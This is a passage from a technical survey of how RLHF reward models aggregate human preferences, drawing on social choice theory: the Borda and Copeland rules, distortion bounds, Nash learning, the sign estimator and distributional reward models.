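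Siththaranjan and colleagues give a general version of this. Each person likes some share of the sampled responses less than a given response, with ties counting half. The response's Borda score is the average of these shares over all people. In effect, the fit replaces people's utilities with percentile ranks. Somebody whose utilities for three responses are 0, 1 and 1,000 has the same influence as somebody whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2.

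This amounts to comparing the strength of different people's preferences. It assumes that the difference in utility between the worst and best sampled responses is the same for everyone, and that every step between them is equally large. Pooled choices can't confirm either assumption. For example, the 40% might see almost no difference between B and C, but the Borda score counts that step as much as any other. The response with the highest Borda score can therefore have a much lower average utility than another response.

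The number of steps between two responses in a ranking is still some evidence of how strongly a person prefers one to the other. If they place eighty varied responses between the two, the gap is probably larger than if they place only one there. But this works only if the sampled responses are spread fairly evenly over the range of quality, and developers don't usually choose them for that.

Counting steps also makes the Borda rule violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is how it can satisfy the other conditions of Arrow's theorem. Here, A would win by 1.6 to 1.4 if the 40% moved C to the bottom of their ranking, even though they would still rank A and B in the same order.

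Annotators could exploit this. Suppose the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B. B's total drops to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such incentives make RLHF vulnerable to people who misreport their preferences. Dai and Fleisig are less worried, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule rather than one winner. They cite work on simpler classifiers in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the result substantially. A single hired annotator could not reach that level, though a campaign among a chatbot's users perhaps could on a contested topic.

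### How the sampled responses affect the result

The reward for a response depends on the other responses in the sample, because percentile ranks do. If the developer forms each pair from two independent draws, and C makes up a share $w$ of the draws, then A's Borda score minus B's is $0.1 - 0.5w$. A ranks above B if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and below B if C makes up more. The responses usually come from the language model under training or an earlier version of it, so changing the model can reverse the order of A and B.

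The same dependence makes the reward sensitive to near-duplicates. Language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Suppose the developer starts with A, B and C and then adds three paraphrases of A, with people evenly split on which wording is best. C is now one response in six, so A overtakes B by 2.7 to 2.6. If the developer adds three paraphrases of B instead, B also loses first place to A, by 3.0 to 2.9, because the sample contains more copies of B.

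*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turns this problem into a formal requirement. When a developer adds a response very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of all other responses should hardly change. The standard fit doesn't meet this requirement. The paper's solution is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents, measured as the probability that a random point in that space is closer to it than to any other sampled response. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, so that paraphrases share the influence a single response would have had. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, adding paraphrases of A only divides A's third among A and its paraphrases, so C keeps its third and B stays first.

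The weighted fit removes the effect of accidental repetition, but it makes the result depend on how the developer measures distance between responses. A would come first under a measure that gave C's region only a sixth of the space. The developer can't tell from the annotators' choices which measure is right.

The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences change gradually as the text changes, so it doesn't cover small edits that everybody notices. In the example, C could be B with a spelling mistake, because both groups rank it directly below B. The misspelled copy then lifts B above A. Weighting doesn't prevent this. If A represents half of the space and B and C split the other half equally, C has a weight of a quarter, which is still more than a fifth.

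### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair, keep only the majority's choice and then fit the model. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority. Every share $p(a,b)$ becomes 0 or 1, so a response's total equals that number. In the example, A beats both rivals, B beats only C, and C beats neither, so A comes first.

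*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends the majority vote because it guarantees the highest score to any response that beats every other by majority. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it, and leaving out C can't change the order of A and B. But if they form a cycle, the number of wins again depends on which responses are in the sample. The vote also discards the size of each majority, counting 51 to 49 the same as 99 to 1, so the objection that Borda ignores strength of preference applies even more to Copeland.

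It is unclear how often developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems do this and treat the minority's choices as noise. According to Xiao and colleagues, each comparison usually has at most one label, so a majority vote would change nothing in many public datasets. Each description may fit different datasets, and a developer can check which one applies by counting the labels on each pair.

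Xiao and colleagues also offer the single label as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite its theoretical flaws. If each pair has one label, every recorded share is 0 or 1, and the fit gives the highest score to a response that wins all its recorded comparisons. But that response needn't be the majority's favourite. Suppose three different people, drawn at random from the example population, each label one of the three pairs. A has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of winning both its comparisons, and B has a 40% chance. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. A is therefore less likely than B to get the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other responses.

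A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If it can't distinguish them in any way that matters to the annotators, their single labels combine to give roughly the original 60–40 split, and the model again follows the Borda rule. The explanation seems strongest when people mostly agree, but the choice of rule matters least in those cases.

### When the reward contradicts everyone

If each response's score can be set independently, the standard fit always scores $a$ above $b$ when everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. Anyone who prefers $b$ to a third response also prefers $a$ to it, so $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other response, and it beats $b$ directly. But actual reward models also have to score new responses, so they use parameters shared across responses, which can make them score $b$ above $a$ even when everyone prefers $a$.

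*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for the simplest case, in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The failure can occur even if each annotator also ranks responses by their own weighted sum. The Bradley–Terry fit can also fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking that some weighted sum would have matched. The same is true of a broad class of other convex loss functions. Taking a majority vote on each pair doesn't help, because the paper also shows that any linear method that uses only the majorities' choices must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference.

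*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example with only one annotator. Suppose the features are length and warmth, and the annotator cares ten times as much about warmth. Response $a$ is one unit longer than $b$ and equally warm. Response $c$ is 0.01 units shorter than $b$ and 0.01 units warmer. The annotator ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$. Suppose also that the overall size of the reward's weights is limited, so more weight on one feature means less on the other. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in length, while the third involves only tiny differences. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on length and ranks $b$ above $c$.

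With one annotator and no limit on the weights, the developer could make them larger until the model got all three comparisons right. This fails when two groups of annotators want opposite things, because any large gap in scores fits one group's choices very badly, which keeps the weights small. Training then sets the weights to reduce the total error most, so the scores may not reflect a unanimous preference over a minor difference.

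The proof by Ge and colleagues uses three responses that two groups rank in opposite orders, plus a near-copy of each. The groups agree on how to rank one of the responses against its copy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that pair as differing only by "a vanishing perturbation". (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out an incorrect parameter value in the proof, but correcting it doesn't change the result.) One might conclude that the failure affects only trivial differences, or that a more flexible model would avoid it.

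Hollender and Kraiczy give reasons to doubt both. They prove that unanimity can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed number of units and a suitable bound on its parameters. In their polynomial example, two annotators care only about the first of two features and a third cares only about the second. Across almost all the sampled responses, more of the first feature comes with less of the second. The majority's choices favor a reward that rises with the first feature, but a reward that rises as the second feature falls fits the same data. Hollender and Kraiczy position the responses so that the best fit is close to minus the sum of the two features. They then add a pair in which one response has slightly more of both features. All three annotators prefer that response, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

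The small difference is needed only for the proof. A new response with much more of both features would score much lower, although all three annotators would like it much better. More flexible models need larger counterexamples. For a polynomial of degree 10, this construction takes 112 responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers of any fixed size, which would include the language models that developers build reward models on.

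Large groups of annotators rarely agree perfectly, so Hollender and Kraiczy find the problem more pressing when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the judgments. A response could then get a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less harmful.

### What linear rewards can achieve

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those over unseen responses, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and all involve differences of the same size. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough on its own. A developer can equalise the sizes by rescaling each difference before the fit, but balancing the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even when both conditions hold, the reward can go against a majority's preference.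 Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that matters, since strict majority rule would switch the reward from one group's view to the other's when support moves from 49% to 51%.

Ge and colleagues changed the rule instead. Their method fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that a linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This satisfies both conditions, but it relies on the strong assumption that each annotator's ranking is linear in the features. If three responses lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it excludes four of the six possible rankings.

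*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops this assumption and measures how far the preferences are from what a linear reward can express. The method adds a separate correction to each response's weighted sum and finds the smallest total correction under which the reward respects every unanimous preference and, as far as cycles permit, every majority preference. A solution always exists, but new responses have no correction, so only the weighted sum can be used after training. A second version of the method therefore also penalises comparisons that the weighted sum gets wrong on its own.

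The paper tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. Over samples of 500 questions, the weighted sum from a standard Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The new method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. These rates are for the comparisons used in the fit, so they don't show how well either method would rank new statements. Some of the 22.7% may also come from Borda's rule itself, which can reverse majority preferences even with free scores. Borda's rule never reverses a unanimous preference, so it can't explain the 2.2%. That figure suggests that reversals of unanimous preferences are uncommon with ordinary text features but do happen outside specially constructed examples.

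Better features should bring a reward model closer to the ideal case in which each response's score can be set independently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the model's error into a part due to responses that its features can't tell apart and a part due to preferences that no single score can match. Suppose that majorities prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A model that can't distinguish the first response from the third has to give them equal scores, so it can't represent the majority's preference between them. A model that distinguishes all three still can't fit the whole cycle, because no set of scores can. Richer features therefore reduce the first kind of error but expose more of the second. In experiments on three sets of real preferences, about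 jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

### What Arrow's theorem implies for alignment

In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. Dai and Fleisig caution against applying results about elections to RLHF without adjustment. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each annotator compares only a few, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Some conditions from voting theory lose their meaning in this setting. For example, one condition says that an option must win if most people rank it first, but it is unclear how to apply this to a reward model, which doesn't choose a single winner. Dai and Fleisig restate other conditions so that they cover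 unseen responses and people outside the sample.

The theorem still applies to reward models despite these differences. It holds for any three responses to one prompt, and having more responses or fewer comparisons doesn't change that. The only possible exception is that people's preferences might follow the features closely enough to rule out many rankings, which would violate Arrow's assumption of an unrestricted domain. But linear models already assume that preferences follow the features, and the standard fit does worse with them than with free scores, because it can violate unanimity as well as independence.

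Dai and Fleisig are right, however, that the theorem does not show democratic input to be unworkable. They call that conclusion naive because which conditions matter depends on the decision. The standard reward model already avoids the contradiction by giving up independence, and how much harm this does depends on how varied the sampled responses are.

The right rule may also differ between prompts. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule. They contrast how best to explain a mathematics problem with how best to discuss a conspiracy theory. Developers who pool all choices into one reward model apply the same rule to both.

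## Estimating average utility from anonymous choices

Borda scores rank responses by their average percentile, which can be a poor guide to average utility. A developer might still hope to estimate average utility from the same data, because choices contain some information about how strongly people feel. Someone who barely cares which of two responses is better picks almost at random, while someone who cares a lot picks the same one nearly every time. If one person made the same comparison often enough, the developer could estimate how strong the preference was from how consistent the answers were. But in the simplest case of pooled data, many people make one choice each, and the developer doesn't know who made which.

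### Why more people don't help

Suppose that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but with their own utilities. A person who favours the first of two responses by $d$ then picks it with probability $\sigma(d)$. Here are four possible populations:

| Population | Choices for the first response | Average difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 25% favour the first by 4, 75% favour the second by 0.67 | 50% | +0.5 |
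| 75% favour the first by 0.67, 25% favour the second by 4 | 50% | −0.5 |
| 25% favour the first by 4, 75% favour the second by 1 | 45% | +0.25 |

In the second population, the minority picks the first response 98% of the time and the majority picks it 34% of the time. The overall probability of picking the first response is therefore 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.34 = 0.50. The average utility difference is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 0.67, or about +0.5. Swapping the two responses gives the third population.

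The developer can't tell the first three populations apart, no matter how many people they ask, because in all three each choice is equally likely to go to either response. A million choices would show that the chance is very close to 50%, but all three populations would remain possible. In the fourth population, most choices go to the second response, although the first has the higher average utility.

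The difficulty comes from the curve that relates utilities to choices. Someone whose utilities for two options differ by 4 already makes the same choice 98% of the time. Doubling the difference to 8 doubles its contribution to the average difference but adds less than two percentage points to the choice probability. If the probability rose in a straight line, the share of choices would give the average difference exactly, and Halpern and colleagues note that this works for no other shape. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, mention an older voting model with this property, in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so the vote totals are unbiased estimates of total utility.

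The resulting mistakes can be large. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by $M$ points. The first option gets at least 51% of the choices however large $M$ is, so the standard reward model gives it the higher score. If $M$ is 100, average utility is 29.3 points lower with the first option than with the second.

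### Choice noise as the common unit

These averages already compare people. Subtracting the majority's 0.67 from the minority's 4 makes sense only if both numbers are in the same unit, and choices provide such a unit only with the help of an assumption. To see it, write the choice formula with a separate consistency $\beta_i$ for each person:

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(u_i(a) - u_i(b))\big)$$

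A high $\beta_i$ means little noise, so person $i$ nearly always picks the response with the higher utility. (This is not the $\beta$ that sets the penalty for drift in policy training.) Choice probabilities depend only on the product of consistency, $\beta_i$, and utility. Someone with utilities ten times as large and a tenth of the consistency would choose each response with the same probability. Even unlimited choices from one person therefore can't determine consistency and the scale of utility separately.

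Developers usually avoid the problem by setting $\beta_i$ to the same value for everyone. This defines one unit of utility as the difference at which any person picks the better response a fixed percentage of the time, which is 73% if $\beta_i$ is 1.

Suppose Ines and Tom would gain equally from getting their favourite replies. Ines reads carefully and picks hers 88% of the time, while Tom picks his 73% of the time. If we assume their choices are equally noisy, we estimate her preference at 2 units and his at 1, so summing utilities gives hers twice the weight. That would be right if she cared twice as much. But Tom may have been tired, reading in his second language, or unsure which reply would help him. In each case, his choices would look the same and his preference would count for less than it should.

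Standard training doesn't maximise average utility even in these units. Aouad and colleagues study a simple case in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the feature differences between sampled responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that they choose one response over the other, so people who choose confidently get a lower weight. The variance is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for a choice made with 98% probability.

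As a person's preferences get stronger, the weight the fit gives them shrinks at roughly the same rate, so the person's influence, which is the product of the two, levels off. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit ignores the most confident people in the limit. For somebody whose utility differences between responses have a standard deviation of 1, making all their preferences ten times as strong multiplies their influence by about 1.9, and making them a hundred times as strong has almost no further effect. This is consistent with the 70% and 30% example, where the minority still has 30% of the choices however much it has at stake.

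### Counting just-noticeable differences

The idea of using people's ability to tell options apart as a common unit of utility is much older than reward models. In his 1879 essay *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth proposed that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Psychologists now define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest change a person detects at some fixed rate, typically 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a person picks the better response 75% of the time when $\beta_i$ times the utility difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Adding up utilities on a common noise scale therefore counts everyone's just-noticeable differences equally.

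Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that choices alone can supply this unit. They start from an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with $n$ grains of sugar and one with $n+1$. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, nobody would care how much sugar was in their coffee. Luce's model avoids this by saying that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if $u(x) - u(y) > \delta$, where $\delta$ is that person's just-noticeable difference. Doubling both $u$ and $\delta$ changes nothing, but the number of noticeable steps between two options stays the same whatever scale one uses. Dividing each person's utility by their own $\delta_i$ puts everyone on a scale of such steps, and the proposed measure of social welfare is the sum

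$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(x)}{\delta_i}$$

Argenziano and Gilboa derive this sum from a condition they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person's bundle of goods, society should prefer it exactly when that person does. Society must therefore favour every improvement the person can notice and be indifferent to any change the person can't. This makes one noticeable step for any person worth one noticeable step for society, a principle they describe as "one person, one jnd" (just-noticeable difference). Repeating the argument person by person produces the sum.

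The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already reached the same result in a different way. *Bentham or Bergson?* (Ng, 1975) relies on a majority condition, under which society should prefer an option if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Ng called the result unweighted utilitarianism, while Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted. Ng shows in a later reply to them that the two are equivalent, because he had set everyone's just-noticeable difference to one from the start.

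Both versions give unit comparability without comparing levels of utility. But people disagree about whether someone who notices more should count for more. Edgeworth concluded that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means", and he thought that this capacity rose with a person's place in the scale of evolution. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a less offensive case with the same structure, in which a connoisseur and a novice share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many steps in quality between the bottles and the novice perceives few, so maximizing the sum of their utilities gives the connoisseur the better bottle. Many people find this unfair, partly because the connoisseur may have a refined taste from being rich enough to practise. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that, in a model covering several periods, it could be best to give the novice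 good wine now so that both can appreciate it later.

Another objection concerns losses too small to notice. If everybody gave one cent to the same person, that person would become rich and nobody else would feel the loss. Consistency doesn't require society to approve this, because it covers only changes that leave everyone else's bundle exactly as it was. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that Ng's condition is more vulnerable, since it would count a one-cent transfer between two people as an improvement if only the recipient noticed. Ng answers that his condition would not support everybody giving a cent to one person, because it requires at least half the people to gain noticeably. He accepts the transfer between two people, provided it has no hidden drawbacks, and adds that it would also increase the sum derived from Consistency.

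Ng also limits the claim that choices alone are enough. The argument from Consistency requires that people care only about their own goods and that nothing shared by everyone changes. Chatbot feedback often breaks both requirements. Annotators judge replies that other people will receive, and a change in a shared policy affects all its users at once. Ng repairs the argument by holding other people's utilities constant instead of their goods, but he says choices alone are then no longer enough.

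In Argenziano and Gilboa's most persuasive examples, people who notice a difference are also affected by it. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, and the distance matters more to them than to other drivers. The connection seems weaker for text. A copy editor may reliably notice a misplaced comma without caring much about it, while a person in distress may be unable to tell which of two replies will help, even though the choice matters a great deal.

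### How much average utility a method can lose

The table of four populations shows that average utility isn't identifiable from anonymous choices, even if one accepts choice noise as the unit. A method might still come close to the best achievable average utility. Its *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst population, people get half the average utility they could have had.

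Theorists first used distortion to study elections in which voters always choose the option they prefer. In that setting, the Borda rule has infinite distortion, and the distortion of any rule, even a randomised one, must grow with the number of options. Noisy choices allow lower distortion because how often people make "mistakes" depends on how much they care.

Gölz and colleagues worked out by how much. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same noise parameter $\beta$, and that the number of people is unlimited. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

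$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The table gives this minimum for three values of $\beta$. It also gives the upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove on the distortion of standard training when nothing limits how far the policy may move from the reference model.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response that is better by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard training, no limit on drift |
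|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent choices make the guarantee worse. When people almost always pick the response they prefer, their choices reveal little beyond rankings. When $\beta$ is small, the relevant part of the logistic curve is nearly straight, so the choices preserve average utilities almost exactly, though the developer needs many more choices to average out the noise. Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic value of $\beta$ by supposing that a user would pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a minimum distortion of about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

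A simple example shows why no method can do better. Suppose that $\beta$ is 5 and there are a thousand responses. About 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. With these shares, every response wins half its comparisons against every other, so a method can only guess from the data which response is special. The special response has an average utility of about 0.0247 and each of the others has about 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53.

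The same number comes from bounding the logistic curve by straight lines. At $\beta = 5$, the curve is steepest where two utilities are equal, and there the choice probability rises at a rate of $\beta/4 = 1.25$ per unit of utility. Across the whole range from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1, it rises by only 0.493. If $U(x)$ is the average utility of response $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share of choices it wins against $y$, it follows that

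$$p(x,y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.25\,U(x) - 0.493\,U(y)$$

The inequality holds for each person. Because its right side is linear in utilities, it also holds for averages over everyone, whereas the curve itself can't be averaged this way. The minimum distortion is the ratio of the two slopes, 1.25 to 0.493, which is 2.53.

Standard training, which follows the Borda rule, compares two responses by how well each does against the sampled responses. The proof therefore has to use the straight lines twice, which makes the upper bound on distortion the square of the minimum. Gölz and colleagues also show that, for large $\beta$, the distortion of standard training is at least about $\beta$, or twice the minimum. Nobody has yet determined where the distortion lies between $\beta$ and roughly $\beta^2/4$.

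A limit on how far the policy may drift from the reference model makes the worst case much worse. The distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Consider three responses with $\beta = 10$:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response c is by far the best on average, and a is about a hundred times as good as b. Both a and b lose to c almost every time, but because of the tiny minority, b wins 0.10% of its comparisons with c and a wins 0.06%. If almost all the data are comparisons with c, the fit gives b a higher score than a. This matters when the policy can't switch to c because the reference model almost never produces it and the limit on drift keeps the policy from producing it much more often. Training then shifts the policy from a to b, and average utility ends up at about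 a hundredth of what it could have been.

This example depends on training comparisons that differ greatly from what the reference model produces. Developers often sample responses from a model similar to the reference model. When the two match exactly, Gölz and colleagues know of no example as bad as this one, and they leave the true distortion as an open question. The result also assumes that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Without that assumption, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit at any $\beta$. They note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with the same kind of fit, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

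### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A *maximal lottery* attains the minimum distortion without estimating anybody's utility. It selects a response at random, using probabilities derived from a two-player game. Each player picks a response, and the first player's payoff is the share of people who prefer the first player's response minus the share who prefer the second's. A player who picks using the maximal lottery does at least as well as the opponent on average, whatever the opponent picks. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

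If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. If there is no such response because majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses randomly among several responses. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The lottery then picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2, and C with probability 1/6. Against an opponent who always picks A, it gains 0.30 (65% − 35%) when it picks C and loses 0.10 (55% − 45%) when it picks B, so its average gain is 1/6 × 0.30 − 1/2 × 0.10 = 0. Its average gain is also zero against an opponent who always picks B or always picks C. Adding exact duplicates of a response doesn't change the total probability that the lottery gives to that response and its copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-duplicates can.

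Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this game to whole policies. Instead of a reward model, it uses a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. The developer then trains the policy against versions of itself to find one that wins at least half the time against any rival. The game applies the same penalty to both policies for moving away from the reference model.

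The proof that this attains the minimum takes one step. The rivals include the policy with the highest average utility, and the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against that one too. Putting the Nash policy and the best policy into the straight-line inequality at $\beta = 5$ gives

$$0 \;\le\; 1.25\,U(\text{Nash}) - 0.493\,U(\text{best})$$

so the best policy's average utility is at most 2.53 times that of the Nash policy. The argument works just as well with a limit on drift, as long as the limit applies to both. It also holds for any way of sampling the pairs, provided that every pair has some chance of coming up.

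The maximal lottery is based on majorities, and it is the best method for average utility only in the sense that no other method has a better worst case on these data. In the population where 70% of people prefer one option by 1 point and 30% strongly prefer the other, it always picks the first option, as standard training does. The guarantee still holds because utilities are between 0 and 1, which limits how much the 30% can lose. The guarantee covers only the average over everyone, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to subgroups of users.

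### The sign estimator

A developer can avoid the loss altogether by assuming more about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that preferences are symmetric around the average. For any two responses, people whose preference is stronger than average by some amount must be as common as people whose preference is weaker by the same amount. (They state the condition for each response separately, but their proof requires it for differences between responses.) Normal distributions have this property, and economists use them in their standard models of varied tastes.

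Under this assumption, the majority always favours the response with the higher average utility, though the size of the majority doesn't show how much higher it is. If the two averages are equal, symmetry makes each response win half the choices. Raising everyone's utility for either response then raises that response's share above half.

The *sign estimator* uses this fact to fit the reward model differently. Standard training rewards the model for large score differences in the right direction and penalises large ones in the wrong direction. The sign estimator counts only how often the chosen response gets the higher score. This count jumps whenever two scores change order, so it is hard to optimise directly, and Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. If utilities are weighted sums of features, the method recovers the direction of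 the average weights. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Earlier methods for equally general populations converge much more slowly as the number of features grows.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on interviews of about 500 questions each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these probabilities, treated those utilities as the true ones, and generated choices from them. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit was 63° from the true average direction and the sign estimator was 41° from it, where 90° would mean no relation. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs on which the reward disagreed with the true average from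 about 13% to under 8%, and it did better than a method that sorted people into groups using several choices from each person.

The researchers didn't make the twins' preferences symmetric, so the method seems to work despite some asymmetry. But they used the same noise scale to derive every twin's utilities from choice probabilities. The experiment therefore tests how well each method recovers an average in units of choice noise, not whether that is the right unit.

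Symmetry is most doubtful when the stakes are highest. If a reply mildly pleases most people and seriously harms a few, preferences are skewed, and the majority can favour the worse reply. In the 70% and 30% example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard training, the sign estimator makes the same mistake. If majority preferences in the pooled data form a cycle, the symmetry assumption must be false, because average utilities can't form one. But a consistent majority ranking doesn't confirm symmetry, since all four populations at the beginning involve only two responses and can't produce a cycle.

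### When ranges or noise differ between people

All the distortion bounds assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same $\beta$. Neither assumption follows from the data, and each is a claim about how different people's utilities compare.

The upper limit of 1 restricts how much any one person can have at stake. If some people's utilities run from 0 to 2 instead, halving everybody's utilities and doubling $\beta$ leaves every choice unchanged. The guarantee for $\beta = 5$ therefore weakens from 2.53 to 5.0, the bound for $\beta = 10$. If a few people might have a hundred times as much at stake as the rest, the guarantee is nearly worthless.

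Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the population with the special response, the averages were 0.0247 and 0.0098. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response leaves the choices and the difference between the averages unchanged, but lowers the ratio from 2.53 to about 1.01. That population has a high distortion partly because almost nobody has much at stake, and the averages differ by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other populations have lower ratios but larger losses. At $\beta = 5$, if 42% of people favour the first of two responses by 1 and 58% favour the second by 0.36, each wins about half the choices, yet the first is better by 0.21 on average.

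Differences in noise weaken the guarantee too. If $\beta_i$ varies between people, the straight-line argument still works if we use the steepest slope of any person's curve and the smallest total rise. For $\beta_i$ between 2 and 8, the slope is 2 and the rise is 0.38, so the distortion of Nash learning is at most about 5.3. As the lowest $\beta_i$ approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity. Someone who clicks at random may have a lot at stake, but no method can learn this from their choices.

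When ranking responses by average utility, the size of these differences matters less than whether they are correlated with people's preferences. If noise is unrelated to preferences, an average in units of choice noise ranks responses in the same order as the true average, because on average noise scales every preference by the same factor. Suppose instead that half the users are reading in a second language. They prefer a plainly worded reply by 1 point and have a $\beta_i$ of 1. The other half prefer a more elaborate reply by 0.8 points and have a $\beta_i$ of 2. The plain reply is better on average by 0.1 points, but in units of choice noise the elaborate reply leads by 0.3, and users choose it 55% of the time. Standard training, Nash learning and the sign estimator would all favour the elaborate reply, and no one could detect the mistake from the anonymous choices alone.

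## Reward models that learn a distribution of utilities

A standard reward model can give the same score to a response that everyone finds passable and one that half the users love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, which could tell the two apart by giving each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single number.

### Hidden context

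The distribution is meant to capture *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the grants out spares these users a small annoyance but could deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college. Income is hidden context because it influences which responses users prefer, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the responses.

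Hidden context can also be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion they were told to apply, or a lapse of attention. The theory represents all of these with a variable $z$, so that a response $a$ has utility $u(a,z)$, and the annotator picks the response with the higher utility given the current $z$. Two people who disagree look the same in this notation as one person who keeps changing their mind, because in both cases $z$ varies from one choice to the next.

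### Two ways to represent the distribution

The *mean-and-variance* model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution. To predict a choice, it draws one utility for $a$ and one for $b$, and $a$ wins if its draw is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

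where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training works as it does for the standard reward model, with this formula in place of Bradley–Terry. A large $\sigma$ pulls a response's results towards 50%, whatever it competes with. Against a plain reply with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, a reply with mean 1 and the same standard deviation wins 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3 it would win only 63% of the time.

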